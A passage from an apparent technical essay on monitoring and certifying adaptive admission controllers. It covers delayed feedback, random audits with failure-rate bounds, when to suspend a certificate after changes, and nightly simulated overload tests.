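El Halabi and Brandt suggest comparing the delay with the system's memory, the time in which the correlation between early and late values falls to about 37%. For the simplest kind of memory, the correlation left when a result arrives is:

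remaining correlation = e^(−delay / memory)

If traffic has a memory of ten minutes and results take an hour to arrive, only 0.25% of the correlation remains. By then the surge has probably ended, and tightening the threshold would mostly turn away customers in a quiet period. In simulations of this kind of data, adapting helped mainly when the delay was shorter than the memory. The ratio of delay to memory was a less reliable guide for other kinds of data.

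Delayed results also take up tracking capacity. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers systems that can track only a limited number of pending results and so lose some of them. Suppose the monitoring software can follow 1,000 open requests. If arrivals rose to 120 a second for one minute and all were admitted, 1,200 requests would be left waiting, and the software would lose track of some of them when response times were longest.

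Operators can often monitor a system by checking a random sample of recent cases instead of collecting every result. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) use such a sample to calculate an upper limit on the recent failure rate. If the limit is above the tolerated rate, the system switches to a fallback and may return to an earlier version or retrain. The limit stays valid however often the operator looks at it, but the sample must be random because checking only suspicious cases would distort the rate. They report almost no safety violations in tests on image recognition and an artificial data stream, but they did not test a closed loop.

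This approach works better for failure rates of a few percent than for very low ones. The admission service would need four months to repeat its 3,000 clean hours, so if conditions changed last week, most of that evidence would be out of date.

### When to suspend a certificate

Failures can take a long time to show up, so the operator should also monitor the changes that could cause them. The log should contain the same seven variables as the tests, along with the controller's version and settings, each use of the fallback and the number of copies in service. If the controller chooses at random, the log should include the probability of each action, because otherwise the weights for reweighting would have to be guessed. For each case, it should show when the result arrived, or that it never did, and whether the case was audited at random or because somebody was suspicious.

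| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New controller version or settings | Suspend the certificate and repeat the tests |
| Different capacity, hardware or sensors | Suspend it and retest with the new measurements |
| Clients or other surroundings react differently | Suspend it, update the simulator and repeat the stressed tests |
| More copies than the tests covered | Return to the tested number until new tests pass |
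| Known conditions become more or less common | Reweight the results, and suspend the certificate if the new limit is too high |
| A random audit's upper limit exceeds the tolerated rate | Switch to the fallback and investigate |
| Conditions briefly leave the operating domain | Use the fallback until they return |

Even a small change of settings is a reason to repeat the tests. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a limit calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next, and the overtaking experiment shows that a more cautious setting can be more dangerous. Developers may object to repeating every test, and an allowance like the one for the car and pedestrian is a reasonable compromise if someone can justify the value of β. Otherwise the operator can keep running the previous version, whose certificate still applies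 as long as nothing else has changed.

The case in the last row of the table doesn't call for suspension, because the certificate never covered those conditions. But frequent departures from the operating domain suggest that the domain no longer describes the service.

### Why audits of ordinary days miss the next overload

Suppose an update leaves the controller's behaviour unchanged in ordinary hours but makes it fail whenever more than 98 requests a second arrive. Each week, the operator audits 45 of the 168 hours at random and finds no failures. The operator can conclude with 90% confidence that at most 5% of that week's hours failed. This conclusion is correct but almost irrelevant to the problem, because only one hour in 50,000 is busy enough to reveal it. Weekly audits of this size would include such an hour about once in 21 years.

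The grid audit has less of this weakness. It also runs on ordinary days, but each case it samples is a simulated outage, so it tests the grid under stress from its current state. The operator of the admission service could similarly draw 45 overloads at random every night from a list of surges, faults and bursts of retries, and simulate an hour of each with the current controller. At one second per simulated hour, this would take less than a minute. The simulations should use the capacity and retry rates from that day's logs, so that a gradual loss of capacity shows up before the next surge.

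A night of simulations without a failure would show, with 90% confidence, that the controller fails in at most 5% of the overloads on the list. This limit doesn't cover overloads missing from the list, and it depends on the simulator just as the grid audit depends on its power-flow model. When a real overload occurs, the operator should compare it with the simulation, even if the controller worked well, because data from real overloads are scarce.
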